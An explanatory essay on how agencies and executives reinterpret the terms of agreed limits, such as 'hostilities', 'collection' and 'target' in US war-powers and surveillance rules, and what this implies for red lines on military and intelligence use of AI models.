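# How constrained parties redefine the terms of agreed red lines, and what this means for limits on AI use

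## How an agreed limit gets its meaning

A red line is a use or an act that an agreement, law or policy forbids regardless of the benefit. Legislatures draw red lines for spies and soldiers, and AI companies now write them into the terms on which they sell their models. Someone has to decide what the wording of a red line covers, and quite often it is the constrained party, meaning the agency, army or company whose conduct the limit restricts.

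Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who reports to Congress that US forces have entered "hostilities" has 60 days to end them, unless Congress authorises more. Most people would call months of air strikes hostilities, but in 2011 the Obama administration argued that its strikes on Libya were not, because the mission, the risk of escalation and the risk to US forces were all limited. In late 2025 the Trump administration argued much the same about lethal strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs, citing a lack of risk to US service members, even though it also held that the strikes were part of an armed conflict, the legal term for a war. FCNL's *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of “Hostilities”* (2026) describes both episodes. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, considers the claims incompatible with what Congress intended.

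Who decides what the words of a limit mean, and what can the constraining party (the one that asked for or imposed the limit) do if it disagrees? These questions became pressing for AI in 2026, when Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether the military could use Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. The older cases, mostly from surveillance, are much better documented.

### Four powers

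For a limit to bind, someone has to define its terms, and someone has to interpret them in cases the drafters never considered. Someone also has to monitor the constrained party, and someone has to impose a consequence when it crosses the line. Defining and interpreting together make up interpretive authority, the power to decide in practice what a term means.

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981 as a charter for the US intelligence agencies, shows how one branch of government can hold several of these powers. In the Department of Defense's text of *Executive Order 12333*, section 2.3 lets agencies collect, keep or share information about Americans only under procedures that the head of the agency establishes and the Attorney General approves. The agencies therefore draft their own definitions. Where a term has no written definition, its meaning depends on interpretation.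 Section 2.11 forbids anyone employed by the government to engage in assassination, but the order's list of definitions doesn't include that word. Executive-branch lawyers decide whether a drone strike on a named militant counts, and US administrations have taken the view that killing a lawful military target is not assassination.

Access to information is just as lopsided. In January 2011, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, issued a new version of its rulebook for applying the order. The public could not read it until November 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks (Lee, Perlin and Schottenfeld, *Gathering Intelligence*, 2019), and part of it is still secret. Under its closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone could enforce in court against the government.

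The power to punish does not protect a constraining party that has given up everything else, because it may never have occasion to use that power. To establish a violation, it must show what the constrained party did and that the agreed term covers the act. If the constrained party controls what outsiders learn, they may never find out what it did. If they do find out, the constrained party can reply that the act falls outside the term as its own rules define it.

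None of this requires bad faith. Colleagues with a job to do ask an agency's lawyers whether they may do it. The work can go ahead only if the lawyers read the limit permissively, and nobody involved represents the constraining party. After thirty years of such decisions, the accepted meaning of the limit will probably have become more permissive.

The Attorney General must approve the intelligence agencies' procedures, and the order gives the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress access to new ones. These are real checks on the text, but they are weaker than they look, because the Attorney General serves the same president and a committee can read a definition without learning how the agency applies it. In the Libya case, Congress could see the strikes but did not have the final authority to decide whether they counted as "hostilities".

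### Where the meaning moves

The meaning of a limit can shift before anyone signs the agreement. Negotiators may choose a phrase because each side can read it in its own way. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, raised a related worry about Anthropic's ban on "mass surveillance" of Americans. The phrase has no special meaning in US surveillance law, so a court would have to ask the company what it meant.

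It also matters who writes the limit. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated abuses by the intelligence agencies and proposed 96 reforms, along with a charter that Congress would write into law. Before Congress acted, President Ford issued an executive order that adopted many of the recommendations, and the committee's more ambitious bills stalled. President Carter replaced Ford's order in 1978, and President Reagan replaced Carter's in 1981. Many restrictions took effect this way, but any president can rewrite them without asking Congress.

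After a limit is written, the agencies it binds define its terms in their own internal rules. Lee and colleagues studied the rules that agencies wrote to carry out Executive Order 12333, and they attribute the resulting definitions to "discretion, dispersion, and drift": the order leaves the executive wide latitude, each agency uses it separately, and the definitions then diverge between agencies and over time. Their main example is "collection", which the Defense Department defined in 1982 so that an agency could hold a communication without yet having "collected" it. In 2014, President Obama issued a directive that extended some privacy protections to foreigners in "signals intelligence activities", but neither he nor the office of the Director of National Intelligence defined the phrase. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found in 2018 that each agency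 had decided for itself which of its activities the directive covered, and that their decisions differed.

A legal opinion can change what a limit means without changing the text or the manual, and if the opinion is secret, the constraining party keeps believing the old meaning applies. The Nixon administration read a provision of a 1968 crime statute as permission to wiretap US citizens extensively without probable cause or a judge's approval. Courts can produce secret law too. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's rulings are classified when issued, and the Director of National Intelligence must review the significant ones for release. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reported in September that the legal deadline for one such opinion had passed almost two weeks earlier. In the spring, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence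 Committee had asked the administration to publish the court's March 2026 surveillance order within 15 days. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that the administration had still not published it by 4 December. People following the debate over renewing a surveillance law cannot read the court's latest ruling on it.

Some agreements define a limit by referring to another document. A contract may forbid a use "as defined in" a named policy, or require conduct "consistent with" one. If the constrained party owns that policy, it can change the limit by rewriting the policy, without reopening the contract. Such rewrites attract little notice. When the Defense Department replaced its 1982 intelligence manual in August 2016, Lee and colleagues could find hardly any coverage, yet they think the new manual may have changed intelligence practice more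 concretely than Obama's much-publicised directive did. A rewrite can tighten a limit as well as loosen it, but the other party has no vote on the change.

Finally, the meaning of a limit can change through the way people count and classify events in practice. Presidents have treated attacks on the same group or country, sometimes only days apart, as separate short events, each with a new 60-day clock. Critics call this "salami slicing". PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026, as the deadline for the war against Iran arrived, President Trump wrote to Congress that hostilities had "terminated", though his letter also made clear that the war might be far from over. In July he notified Congress that military action had restarted, as CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*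 (2026) reported. A ceasefire had held for months in between, so his claim had some basis. Even so, the deadline lost much of its force without any change to the words "60 days".

### Redefinition, breach and specification

Not every such shift is a trick. A constrained party can also break a limit openly, or apply a general rule to particular cases in the ordinary way.

In an open breach, the party does what it knows the limit forbids. The CIA activities that the Church Committee exposed come close to this. The law that founded the CIA barred it from internal security work, and the committee found that the agency had repeatedly spied on Americans inside the United States. One operation, CHAOS, compiled some 10,000 files on American citizens and groups and indexed 300,000 names. Even there, the agency could say that it had been looking for foreign connections. Still, a breach has the merit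 that people can mostly agree someone broke the rule once the facts are out.

Every general rule needs good-faith specification, because no drafter can list all the cases in advance. Somebody has to decide whether a rule about mail covers email. Agencies can also fail by doing too little of this work. In August 2013 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board complained that agencies had in some cases gone almost three decades without comprehensively updating key procedures under Executive Order 12333, despite dramatic changes in technology. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence, described the problem in 2015, saying that electronic surveillance once meant two alligator clips on a target's telephone line, whereas digital messages now travel the world mingled together. Defining what "collection" means for a fibre-optic cable is therefore part of an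 agency's job.

Redefinition happens when the constrained party keeps the agreed words but changes what they cover, so that it can do something the constraining party thought it had forbidden without admitting a breach. From outside, this can look the same as specification, since both end in a paragraph of a manual. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the constraining party would have accepted the reading if it had known of it when it agreed to the words, and whether it had a chance to object. Readings that always permit what the constrained party wants are also evidence of redefinition, because an honest interpreter should sometimes conclude that an operation it wanted is forbidden.

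These tests can give different results. The Obama administration defended its view of Libya openly and gave reasons that Congress could dispute, which counts in favour of good faith. But its argument greatly weakened the 60-day rule for any air campaign that puts few Americans at risk. Motives are hard to establish in most of these cases, and a limit can be weakened whatever the motives were.

### The law behind the cases

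The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In an ordinary criminal investigation, a search often requires a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause. The amendment's application to foreign intelligence is less settled. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that the government generally needs a warrant to search for Americans in communications it has already gathered by targeting foreigners. The case was on appeal when the Congressional Research Service published *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026).

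Under the traditional procedure of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), passed in 1978, the government must show probable cause that a target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, made up of eleven federal district judges whom the Chief Justice picks, hears these applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024) calls the court a "neutral arbiter" of agency requests. It nearly always hears only from the government. The intelligence agencies' own public guide, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, explains that warning a target would defeat the surveillance, and that judges approve criminal wiretaps the same way. For a novel or significant question of law, the court must appoint an outside adviser to argue about privacy or explain the technology, unless it finds that inappropriate.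 The court can therefore interpret the law, but in most cases no one argues before it for the stricter reading.

In 2008 Congress added Section 702, which allowed the court to approve a programme of surveillance aimed at foreigners abroad for up to a year, without a separate order for each target. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing authorisations remain in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. Congress is still arguing over renewal.

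FISA applies only to what it defines as "electronic surveillance". Roughly, that covers intercepting the communications of people inside the United States and planting listening or tracking devices there. Much other surveillance, including the overseas copying of foreigners' email address books, falls under Executive Order 12333 alone, with no judge involved. The definition therefore also determines who can approve surveillance. James Baker, a former general counsel of the FBI, said that if the definition excludes a type of communication, "somebody else other than the FISA court could approve that".

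In these rules, a US person is mainly a citizen or permanent resident, but the term also covers most companies incorporated in the United States and groups made up largely of Americans. The rules give US persons stronger protection than anyone else. Signals intelligence is intelligence drawn from electronic signals such as calls, emails and radar, and the NSA does most of this work.

The law of armed conflict, which governs how states fight, comes from custom and from treaties, above all the Geneva Conventions. Forces must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and not attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These standards are general, and each side's commanders and military lawyers are the first to judge what counts as "excessive" or "feasible". States also review their own new weapons. Wittes doubts that a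 fully autonomous weapon would clearly pass such a review today, but the military's own lawyers would conduct it.

### Bargained and legislated limits

Congress imposed FISA on the executive branch, which then wrote the detailed procedures. Executive Order 12333 is a president's instruction to his own branch, so the people who impose the limit and the people it binds all answer to him. The restrictions in AI companies' military contracts come from a bargain that either party could have walked away from.

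A company has fewer ways than Congress to respond when it dislikes how a limit it set is interpreted. Congress can rewrite a statute over an agency's objections, call witnesses and withhold money. A company can do none of this. It can refuse to sell, and it may be able to sue over the contract, but refusing to sell restricts only its own product, and the customer can look for another supplier.

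## "Collection" in US intelligence rules

The protections for Americans in Executive Order 12333 begin when an agency "collects" information about them, but the order never defines the word. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, defined it in 1982 in a way that left agencies free to store messages, and perhaps to run software on them, before any limit on collection applied.

### The 1982 definition

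The Department of Defense defines "collected" in regulation 5240.1-R, under the heading "Explanation of undefined terms". Information counts as collected only when an employee of a defense intelligence agency has received it for use in the course of official duties. If a source volunteers information, the agency collects it when an employee "officially accepts" it in some manner. Electronic data counts as collected "only when it has been processed into intelligible form".

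The regulation let a defense agency collect only thirteen categories of information about US persons, such as foreign intelligence or information that the person had agreed to provide. But an agency with a tape of undecoded signals had not yet "collected" anything under the regulation's definition, so it did not have to check whether information about Americans on the tape fitted a category. "Retention" covered only information about US persons that the agency could look up by a name or other identifying data, so a store of raw signals might count as neither collected nor retained. Lee and colleagues give the example of encrypted data, which an agency could gather without having to apply safeguards such as time limits on storage.

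There were decent reasons not to count information as collected as soon as it arrived. If everything an agency received counted, it would break its rules whenever a stranger sent in gossip about a neighbour. People also can't learn much from signals that nobody has decoded. The regulation had separate rules for particular techniques, and electronic surveillance inside the United States required an order from the FISA court or a certification by the Attorney General, however the regulation defined "collected". The definition probably mattered most for interception abroad, where FISA often did not apply. It also mattered more as storage became cheap and an agency could keep a message for years before reading it.

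Under the regulation, all questions of interpretation went to the legal office that advised the agency concerned. Questions that office could not resolve went to the general counsel of the military department or of the Defense Department, and nobody outside the Defense Department had a role.

### "Gathering, plus"

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the military, explained the definition to its staff in plain language in its *Intelligence Law Handbook* (2004). The handbook became public after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and The Intercept published extracts. Its chapter on collecting information about Americans told readers to "stop first and adjust your vocabulary", because the ordinary meanings of words could mislead them. The Army's dictionary defined collection as gathering information from available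 sources, but under the regulation it was "gathering, plus", where the "plus" was "an affirmative act in the direction of use or retention". The handbook acknowledged in a footnote that what counts as an intelligible form "may be somewhat problematic". Staff could also hold information for up to six months without having "collected" it, while a supervisor decided whether they were allowed to collect it.

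The 1982 text doesn't contain that six-month allowance. It let agencies keep information for 90 days while they decided whether they could keep it permanently. According to a Brennan Center report that Lee and colleagues quote, the handbook seems to have relied on a 1988 version of the rules, which the department retracted. So some staff apparently learned a different definition from the one in the published regulation.

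The Intercept called the handbook evidence of an "intentionally deceptive use of the English language". That seems too strong for a training manual that openly defined the words. Lawyers often give ordinary words special meanings, and the 1982 regulation was public. Still, the handbook shows that the DIA knew an ordinary reader would misunderstand "collection". An official who used the word in public without explaining it could hardly call the misunderstanding unforeseeable.

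### Clapper's library

At a public hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions or hundreds of millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir." When Wyden asked again, Clapper said "not wittingly" and added that the agency might collect some inadvertently. Less than three months later, the Snowden leaks revealed that the NSA was obtaining the phone records of millions of Americans.

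Clapper defended himself on 8 June in an interview with Andrea Mitchell of NBC. He asked her to imagine a huge electronic library. The NSA might hold the books, but to him collecting an American's data meant "taking the books off the shelf, opening it up and reading it". He said he and Wyden had "honest differences on the semantics", and described his reply as the "least untruthful" one he could give in public about a secret programme.

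Wyden did not accept this. As a committee member, he knew about the programme from classified briefings but could not disclose it. He said his office had sent Clapper the question a day in advance and given him a chance to amend the answer afterwards. Clapper left it unchanged until the leaks.

The semantic defence has some basis in the rules. The NSA's own rulebook, USSID 18, defined collection separately from the department's rules, as intentionally tasking or selecting identified communications for further processing, with a view to reporting them or keeping them on file. Lee and colleagues think this definition puts collection at an even later stage than the 1982 one does, and that it matches the library metaphor. But the match isn't exact. Under the rulebook, an analyst "selects" by adding a phone number or email address to a computer's scan list, and the computer then isolates the messages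 that match. That can happen before anyone opens a message, so Clapper's meaning was narrower than the NSA's own.

His explanations are also hard to reconcile. Later in June he wrote to the committee's chair that his answer had been "clearly erroneous", apologised, and said that he hadn't thought of the phone-records programme. But if he had been using the special meaning, his answer was accurate and needed no apology, and if he had forgotten the programme, the special meaning was irrelevant. Both accounts are also hard to reconcile with "least untruthful", which suggests that he knew there was something to conceal.

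The NSA also used more than one meaning of "collection". In March 2014 its general counsel, Rajesh De, told the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that the government's receipt of data did count as collection, and called contrary theories "incorrect". He was talking only about surveillance under Section 702, but it is hard to see how a senator could have known which meaning an official had in mind, and Wyden had asked his question in ordinary English.

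### The 2016 manual and the 2021 annex

In August 2016 the department replaced the regulation with Manual 5240.01. Information now counts as collected "when it is received by a Defense Intelligence Component", whether or not the agency keeps it. This applies however the agency obtained the information, even if someone volunteered it. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016) presents the change as a "clarification" that makes all the manual's protections apply upon receipt. That word understates the change, since the old definition had said that receipt alone was not enough. The change mattered because "collected" is, in the words of a news release on the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's website, "a key term that triggers protections". The CIA adopted a nearly identical definition in January 2017.

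Four kinds of information remain outside the definition:

- information that only momentarily passes through an agency's computer system
- material on the internet, or in some other outside repository, that an employee views but does not copy, save, supplement or use
- information that other intelligence agencies or defense components have disseminated
- information that the agency stores for another part of the government and cannot access for intelligence purposes

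Lee and colleagues think these exclusions still leave a lot of information without the order's safeguards. The second exclusion, for instance, might let intelligence staff watch a chat room without formal oversight.

The department also gave agencies more time to decide whether to keep information about a US person. The old regulation allowed 90 days. The new limit is up to five years for information an agency collected intentionally, and up to 25 years for information it picked up incidentally while targeting someone else who was abroad. The department explained that the old 90 days had not started until someone evaluated the information for use, so agencies could in practice hold it for longer. That is true, and a long limit is better than none, but a reader who noticed only the stricter definition would overestimate how much the rules had tightened. According to Nextgov's *Privacy Guidebook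 for Eavesdropping on Americans Draws Flack* (2016), critics thought the manual still let the NSA eavesdrop on a wide range of online conversations.

The new rules came after pressure from outside the department. The Snowden leaks had drawn attention to the procedures, and in 2014 Congress had barred agencies from keeping certain information about US persons for more than five years, with exceptions. Lee and colleagues think that law was the immediate reason for the rewrite.

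For the NSA, less changed at first. The fact sheet confirmed that USSID 18 and an older classified annex on signals intelligence remained in effect, so the NSA kept its own definition of "collection". The Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DOD Intelligence Activities* (2021), a new annex that took effect on 7 January 2021, replaced the older annex and adopted the manual's definition more than four years after the department published the manual. According to *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex*, by David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division, USSID 18 officially remained in force but ranked below the new annex and was being revised. The NSA's *Annex A to Policy 12-3/Annotated DoDM 5240.01* (2022) then reproduced the whole manual with the NSA's name in place of the general terms.

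The annex also separates collection from what follows. Decoding and decryption, which used to mark the point where collection could begin, now belong to a later stage called "processing". Querying, or searching what the NSA already holds, has its own limits. To search for an American's communications with people abroad, the agency needs one of several grounds, such as the person's consent or the Attorney General's approval, which lasts up to 90 days and requires probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power. The NSA can keep unevaluated intercepted material for five years, and its director can add up to twenty more by certifying the need in writing to the congressional intelligence committees.

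### One email under both definitions

Suppose an American in Ohio sends an encrypted email to a supplier in Istanbul. A defense intelligence agency is targeting the supplier and copies the email from a cable outside the United States. The table uses the department's general definitions, not the NSA's separate rulebook.

| Step | 1982 regulation | 2016 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Interception: the agency copies the encrypted email | Not collected, because it is unintelligible | Collected, because the agency has received it |
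| Storage: the email sits in a database | Still not collected | Already collected, and the time limit for evaluation is running |
| Machine search: software decrypts the email and scans it for keywords | Unclear | Already collected |
| Human reading: an analyst opens the email in order to use it | Collected | Already collected |

The third step is unclear under the 1982 text because "only when" makes intelligible form necessary for collection but not sufficient. The general rule still requires an employee to receive the information for use. Lee and colleagues apply both conditions, so on their reading a decrypted email that only software has scanned is not yet collected. Someone could also read the sentence on electronic data as a complete rule of its own, in which case collection happens at decryption. The DIA's version puts collection later than either reading. An analyst who opened the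 email, saw nothing of interest and closed it might never have "collected" it, because the analyst took no step toward using or retaining it.

Under the 2016 text, the answer is simple if the agency ever stores the email. But if a filter on the cable examines each message and drops the ones that don't match, the Ohio email has arguably passed through the agency's system "only momentarily", so the agency has not collected it even though software examined its contents.

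The NSA can still keep encrypted messages longer than unencrypted ones. Under the 2021 annex, the five-year limit for an encrypted message starts when the agency has processed it into "intelligible form". The annex takes that phrase from the 1982 rules but uses it in a different place. If the NSA copied the Ohio email in 2021 and decrypted it in 2031, it could hold the email unevaluated until 2036 without an extension from the director.

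### Machine analysis

Soon after newspapers revealed that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants, John Pike, who ran the defence research site GlobalSecurity.org, considered how the 1982 definition might apply to machines. *When Is Intelligence Considered “Collected”?* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that Pike thought the definition suggested speech-recognition software could create records on US persons, to find patterns that pointed to sleeper cells, and that this "would not be prohibited". He thought the software's results would supply the probable cause by the time a human took an interest in someone. He then asked why the government had not argued this, when it was making much bolder legal claims.

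A likely answer is that FISA regulates the "acquisition" of communications, so a department cannot narrow the statute by redefining "collection" in its own manual. Pike's reading also depends on the requirement that an employee receive the information, because software that turns speech into text has presumably already put the speech into intelligible form.

The 2016 definition removes most of this problem for stored messages. If an AI model reads an email in an agency's database, the agency has already collected that email, and the rules on keeping and sharing it apply whether or not a person has looked at it. The exclusion for momentary passage now matters more for messages that an agency scans in transit and drops, because a language model can assess what a message means before the system discards it, while a keyword filter can only match terms.

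It is harder to say how the limits on querying apply to AI. Under the Department of Defense's 2021 annex, the NSA may process intercepted material to prepare it for analysis, which includes labelling it and combining it with other information. If the agency retrieves the contents of communications "for human inspection" during processing, it must follow the query rules. The processing rules do not mention AI models, and the annex's glossary does not define "query" or "human inspection".

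If a model labels a million stored emails by topic and apparent intent, that looks like processing, and on a literal reading the query rules don't apply until someone retrieves an email to look at it. But if the model then writes a paragraph for an analyst about what the sender in Ohio has been discussing, the analyst learns the substance of the emails without opening any of them. The better reading is probably that a summary written for a human counts as human inspection, because the rule would otherwise protect a message's wording but not what it reveals. A lawyer could still argue that nobody retrieved the contents for human inspection. The case is easier if an analyst asks the model to find the sender's emails. The annex limits queries "intended to retrieve" an American's communications, and that wording doesn't distinguish between searches run by a person and those run by a program.

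There is a case for treating machines differently. Software can discard irrelevant messages without a person reading them, and the annex lists removing information about US persons among the purposes of processing. But the annex is permissive where it deals directly with automated analysis. "Contact chaining" uses algorithms to map who has been in touch with whom, then who those people contacted, and so on. It works on metadata, such as phone numbers, email addresses and times. The NSA may do it regardless of the nationality or location of the people involved, as long as it has a documented intelligence purpose.

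Under the annex, questions about its interpretation go to the NSA's own Office of General Counsel, which refers some of them to the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. So the NSA's lawyers will usually be the first to decide whether a model's summary counts as human inspection, and the annex does not require them to publish their decision.

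## "Targeting" and "incidental" collection under Section 702

The definition of "collected" determines when an agency's rules begin to apply to a message, but Americans' main protection under Section 702 depends on the definition of "target." The section forbids the government to target Americans anywhere, or anyone inside the United States. The NSA can obey that rule and still hold large numbers of Americans' emails, because it targets the person whose account it watches but also receives what others write to that person. The agencies call this "incidental" collection.

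### How the surveillance works

For each yearly approval, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify what kinds of foreign intelligence they want. They also send the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court three sets of rules: for choosing targets, for keeping and sharing what is collected ("minimisation"), and for searching it. The Director's office (ODNI) lists four approved subjects in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026): foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the international drug trade.

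The judge reviews the rules and the agencies' record of following them, but doesn't approve individual targets, which NSA analysts choose. An analyst must have reason to believe the person is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have or communicate intelligence on an approved subject, and must write down the supporting facts. The NSA then "tasks" a selector, such as an email address or phone number that the target uses, and the government directs a communications company to help supply the messages. Justice Department lawyers review each NSA targeting decision afterwards.

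The target need not be a spy or a suspect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) notes that a target under the drugs certification need not have any connection to a foreign power.

The court requires no individual warrants because the Fourth Amendment does not protect foreigners abroad. The amendment does protect the Americans who write to them, but the court applies an exception for foreign intelligence and asks whether the programme as a whole is reasonable. It treats later searches for information about Americans as part of that programme. Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall disagreed in her 2025 Hasbajrami ruling, finding it "paradoxical" to allow warrantless searches of information that Section 702 was designed to avoid collecting.

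If the supplier in Istanbul uses an American email service and an analyst tasks his address, the NSA receives his correspondence with the customer in Ohio. Nobody has targeted the customer, although the NSA may now hold years of the customer's emails to him.

"Incidental" collection need not be small or accidental, though the word suggests it is. When the court examined the drugs certification, it thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages would not be foreign intelligence, and that many of those might concern Americans. Congress must have expected some of this, since it required minimisation rules for Americans' information from the start. The agencies were therefore not imposing a redefinition on Congress when they read "target" in its ordinary sense. But a member of the public who hears that the programme "does not target Americans" could easily think that the NSA doesn't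 have their emails.

### Messages about a target, bundles and reverse targeting

Until 2017 the NSA also acquired messages that were neither to nor from a target, a practice called "about" collection. It did this in "upstream" collection, which takes data from the internet's main cables, by looking for selectors inside messages as well as in the address lines. If the Ohio customer emailed a friend in Canada and typed the supplier's address in the text, the NSA could acquire that email. The government still considered the supplier the target, because the NSA was looking for his address. The practice had some intelligence value, since such messages can reveal unknown associates, but it made "target" a very weak limit on whose messages the NSA could take.

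The court knew about the practice and allowed it, but the public learned of it only through the Snowden leaks. The NSA stopped it in April 2017, after admitting to the court that its analysts had broken the rules by searching upstream data for Americans. Congress banned the practice in 2024, and the statute now forbids intentionally acquiring messages that "contain a reference to, but are not to or from," a target. The court also makes the government report on how it monitors compliance in some upstream collection.

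In 2011 the court learned that upstream collection was also picking up bundles of messages. One internet "transaction" can contain many emails, as when a webmail page loads part of an inbox. If any email in the bundle mentioned a selector, the NSA collected the whole bundle. Judge John Bates wrote in an opinion of 3 October that this was the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. He estimated from a sample the NSA had reviewed that upstream collection might be acquiring as many as 56,000 wholly domestic messages a year.

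The statute bans intentionally acquiring a message when everyone at both ends of it is "known at the time of the acquisition" to be in the United States. The government argued that it was not acquiring the domestic messages intentionally. Bates rejected that argument because the NSA knew what its equipment was picking up and kept using it. He still found no breach of this ban, because the equipment could not determine, when it acquired a particular bundle, whether everyone involved was in the United States. The qualifier "known at the time" therefore permitted collection that the word "intentionally" would not have excused. "Intentionally" also appears in OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

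Bates did rule that the NSA's handling of the bundles violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The NSA then agreed to segregate the riskiest ones and to keep upstream data for two years instead of five. A court outside the agency, with the power to enforce its interpretation, had forced a repair, but only after the government told it what the equipment did, about three years into the programme.

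Reverse targeting means tasking a foreigner in order to read the messages of someone in the United States. The statute forbids it where "the purpose" is to target "a particular, known person" there. An analyst may not task the supplier just to read the Ohio customer's emails. But if the analyst also has a genuine interest in the supplier, reading the customer's emails is arguably no longer "the" purpose. The ban may also not cover an analyst who wants to find out which Americans a foreign group talks to, since none of those Americans is yet "particular" and "known". The Justice Department's reviews should catch obvious cases, but the reviewers depend heavily on the analyst's written explanation.

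An official interested in the customer may not need to do this. If another analyst has already tasked the supplier for a good reason, the official can search the stored messages for the customer's name.

### Searches by name, and the official counts

The FBI defines a "query" as any use of search terms to retrieve "unminimized contents" from the Section 702 data in an FBI system, according to CERL, a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania. Unminimized contents are raw material that nobody has yet sorted under the minimisation rules. With limited exceptions, whoever runs a search must have specific facts suggesting that it will retrieve foreign intelligence. The same rule applies to searches for Americans and foreigners, and neither needs a judge's approval. ODNI stresses that a search collects nothing new and only helps staff review data that the government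 lawfully has. Critics call searches for Americans "backdoor searches", because they let officials obtain an American's messages without the court order they would need to target that American.

ODNI publishes these counts. The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated foreign targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| US-person search terms, FBI | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
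| US-person search terms for message contents: NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata alone, using US-person terms | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

The number of Section 702 targets rose by about 20 per cent in 2025. That year, surveillance and searches under FISA's probable-cause procedures had only 606 targets, 49 of them US persons. The Section 702 figure may overstate the number of distinct targets, since the agencies count each selector separately until they link it to others. However, a single "target" can also be a whole organisation.

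In the two middle rows, the agencies count distinct search terms rather than searches, so an FBI employee who looks up the same email address a hundred times adds one to the total. Other rules inflate the figures. If the FBI runs a batch of 50 searches and one of them concerns a US person, it counts all 50. The FBI also searches a much smaller pool than the NSA, because it receives data only on targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3 per cent of all targets.

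The table doesn't show how many Americans' messages the government has collected, which is the number needed to judge how much "incidental" covers. ODNI publishes no estimate. In 2017 Dan Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that a meaningful count was not feasible, and the agencies have argued that working out who in the data is American would itself invade privacy. That is a fair objection to an exact count, but a weaker one to a rough estimate from a sample, since the NSA produced one for Bates in 2011. The table's counts also exclude searches that use a foreigner's name and return an American's emails.

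### The 2024 reauthorisation

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. A House amendment to require a warrant for most searches of the collected data for Americans' communications failed on a tied vote, 212 to 212. The act instead tightened the FBI's internal controls. FBI staff must write down a justification and get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval before searching for a US person, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. The act also banned FBI searches meant solely to find evidence of a crime, except to address threats to life or meet legal duties to preserve or disclose evidence.

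Congress also widened the programme by adding drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence and expanding the list of companies that must assist. The new category covers "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempts hotels and similar public accommodations, dwellings, community facilities and restaurants, which suggests that Congress thought the wording might otherwise cover them. Read literally, the category could include an office landlord or a firm that repairs routers.

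The government said it wanted something much narrower. In 2022 the court had ruled that a company whose identity is still secret fell outside the old definition, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The New York Times reported that the case concerned data centres. In a letter to Senate leaders in April 2024, the Justice Department promised to use the new category only for the type of provider in that case. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Intelligence Committee, said he would work to narrow the text later, but the definition ODNI printed in April 2026 was still the broad one.

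Here the constrained party offered a narrower reading than the statute's words required, which is better than offering a broader one. But that reading is only a promise about how the executive will use a power the statute gives it. A later administration could drop the promise without asking Congress, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the current one is keeping it, because the type of provider is classified. A company that receives a directive can challenge it before the court, which may be the most useful check.

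### Testing the claim of control

The agencies argue that incidental collection is unavoidable, because no one can know in advance who will write to a target, and a foreign attacker's messages into the United States are among the most important to read. They also argue that it is controlled, because several sets of lawyers review their work and they normally replace an American's name in intelligence reports with a phrase such as "a U.S. person".

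Critics mostly accept the first part. Even the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), which argues for a warrant requirement, describes the collection of Americans' messages as inevitable. The dispute is over what officials may do with those messages afterwards.

For years, the FBI often searched Section 702 data improperly. *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopedia article, reports that violations peaked between late 2020 and early 2021, and that the Justice Department found more than 278,000 searches had broken the FBI's standards. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Differing interpretations of the rules were part of the problem. EPIC (2022), a privacy group, describes an inspector general's finding that FBI and Justice Department lawyers often disagreed over basic definitions in FISA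 and over the standard for a proper search.

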